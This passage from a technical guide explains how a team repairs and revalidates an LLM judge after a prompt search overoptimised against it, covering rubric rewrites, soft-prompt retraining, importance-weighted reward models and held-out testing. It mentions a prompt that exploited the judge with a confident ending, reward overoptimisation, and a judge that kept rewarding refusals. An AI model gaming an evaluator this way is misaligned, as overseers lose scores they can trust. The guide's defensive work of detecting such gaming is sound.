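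Disagreement among judges is a poor substitute for human ratings when correcting a judge. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other (Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069) but came no closer to human ratings. On two other datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with human ratings improved enough to meet the criteria set in advance.

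### Retraining

Retraining can teach a judge distinctions that are hard to put into words, but it takes far more ratings. Janusko and colleagues trained judges on 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies. They trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors placed before the ordinary text, and left the language model unchanged. On 1,941 unseen replies, the trained judges agreed with people better than the same models did when prompted with the annotators' full written guideline.

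Part of that advantage may be luck, because the headline comparison used whichever of two training variants did better on the test for each model. The benefit also shrank on unfamiliar texts. Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha for toxicity of about 0.75 on the original kind of data and 0.41 on a different collection. At $2 per rating, rating 9,615 support replies once each would cost $19,230, so retraining makes sense mainly for a judge that will guide many runs.

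Further ratings can also bring diminishing returns. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model in four rounds. Before each round, they collected preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions and trained a new reward model. Training it on the preferences from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. A larger reward model supplied all the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how people's ratings would have changed.

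### Reusing old ratings

Importance weighting tries to update a judge without new ratings, by giving more weight to the old ratings that are most relevant now. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to reward models. A reward model R learns from pairs of answers, and its usual loss for one pair is

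loss = −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(other answer))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The pairs come from the model as it was before training, so the reward model may be inaccurate on the answers the model writes now. The correction multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [p_now(preferred) × p_now(other)] / [p_old(preferred) × p_old(other)]

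Here p_old is the probability that the original model would write the answer, and p_now is the probability that the current model would. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, the weighted average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on pairs from the current model.

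In practice the weights vary too much to use directly. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 131 times more probable (1.05¹⁰⁰), and a few such pairs would dominate the average. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 and capped their size, which leaves them nearly equal. For example, a pair that has become 10⁴⁰ times less probable keeps about 91% of its weight.

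They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they changed the penalty on movement to measure distance from the current model instead of the original one. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human raters, scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's reference answer.

| Task and model | Standard training | With two retrainings |
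|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, the rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. No people rated the answers in these experiments, and only the first row averages several training runs.

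The weights may account for little of the improvement. In a separate test on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%, and changing only the reference point of the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require retraining the reward model. A comparison with unweighted retraining on the same pairs would show how much the weights add.

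The method also requires the probability of every old answer under both the original model and the current one. A team that used a hosted model may be unable to get these probabilities, and they can be unreliable even when available. Landesberg and Narayan tried to estimate answer quality by weighting old answers. When they compared a model with a copy of itself, every weight should have been 1, but the calculated weights were so uneven that the data was only as informative as a sample 26% of its size. After they smoothed the weights, the method still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time.

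Reweighting the old ratings cannot add information they lack. If none of the rated replies from the original prompt claims that the issue is resolved, the support team would need new ratings of replies that make this claim.

### Why the repair needs its own test

The team cannot use the same ratings to repair the judge and to validate it. An isotonic mapping always has a score gap of zero on the ratings used to fit it. A judge with 50 rated replies in its prompt can copy the human verdicts on them. Revising the rubric causes the same problem less visibly, because the team keeps whichever wording does best on the replies it has been reading.

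In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers tuned a judge prompt on 540 human-labelled items, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, and held back another 108. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.555 on the tuning items but 0.350 on the held-back items. Without the held-back items, the researchers could not have seen that DeepSeek's agreement was inflated. A second judge, Kimi, scored 0.712 on the tuning items and 0.711 on the held-back items, and they chose it as their main judge.

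Even a successful repair may be incomplete. As Kleinkop and colleagues note, a revised judge prompt can bring further failures to light.

### Restarting the search

**Splitting the ratings.** After a confirmed alarm, the support team has ratings of 390 replies from the leading prompt, 130 from the check and 260 from the second sample. It can use all of them to repair the judge and pay for 200 new ratings to test the result. A team that can't afford new ratings can divide the 390 at random into a repair set and a test set before anyone reads the disagreements, keeping replies to the same message in the same set. That test is less reliable because the alarm went off partly because the judge did badly on those particular replies, so almost any change to the judge may look like an improvement.

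**Testing the repair.** Both versions of the judge score the 200 test replies. Suppose the repaired judge corrects 22 of the old verdicts but gets 8 wrong that were previously right. Agreement with the human ratings has risen by 7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. A test of this size would detect such an improvement about 83% of the time. The team should also compare the score gaps, because agreement can improve while the judge still errs mostly in one direction.

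The repaired judge also re-scores the 400 stored replies from the first check, to test whether it has become worse on ordinary replies. The stored replies must not have been used in the repair. If the judge returns no valid verdict for a reply, that reply counts as missing, because a default score would hide a broken prompt, as it did in Wahi's loop with the empty rubric.

The team should decide beforehand what counts as a pass and use the test set once. If the repair fails and the team studies the mistakes, those 200 ratings become part of the data used for repair, and the next attempt needs a new test set.

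**Re-scoring the candidates.** The team may have discarded good prompts because the old judge ranked them too low, as happened when it chose prompt B over prompt A. If the team saved the replies, it can re-score the five highest-ranked prompts from each of the 40 rounds with the corrected judge. Scoring these 20,000 replies costs $200. The team should then test the best few prompts on new messages, because the top prompt's lead will again be partly due to luck.

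The search should restart from the approved prompt unless one of these candidates beats it in a human comparison. Continuing from the leading prompt that exploited the judge is riskier because later prompts would inherit its confident ending. Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the original model was robust, whereas runs from other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A prompt is easier to clean than a trained model because people can read it, but they may not recognize every phrase that raises the judge's score.

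The team should chart the new judge's scores as a separate series, because a pass rate of 92% from the old judge and 81% from the new one doesn't show a decline. To measure the new judge's starting agreement and score gap without further ratings, the team can have it re-score the 400 replies from the first check and the 130 from the approved prompt's own check. This works only if neither set was used in the repair. Later checks should use these figures as their baseline.

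The search will now favour whatever errors the corrected judge still makes. When Liu and colleagues rewrote their gold judge's instructions to stop it rewarding refusals, the judge still rewarded them. The support team should therefore do a full check three rounds after the restart, as it did at the beginning of the run, and then return to its normal schedule.

The test set costs $500 with a quarter of the replies rated twice. The early check costs another $500, plus $300 for its side-by-side comparisons. Including the re-scoring, the restart costs about $1,500, nearly twice what the team spent on the judge in the original search. If the approved prompt is already good enough, the team can deploy it and put off repairing the judge until the next run.
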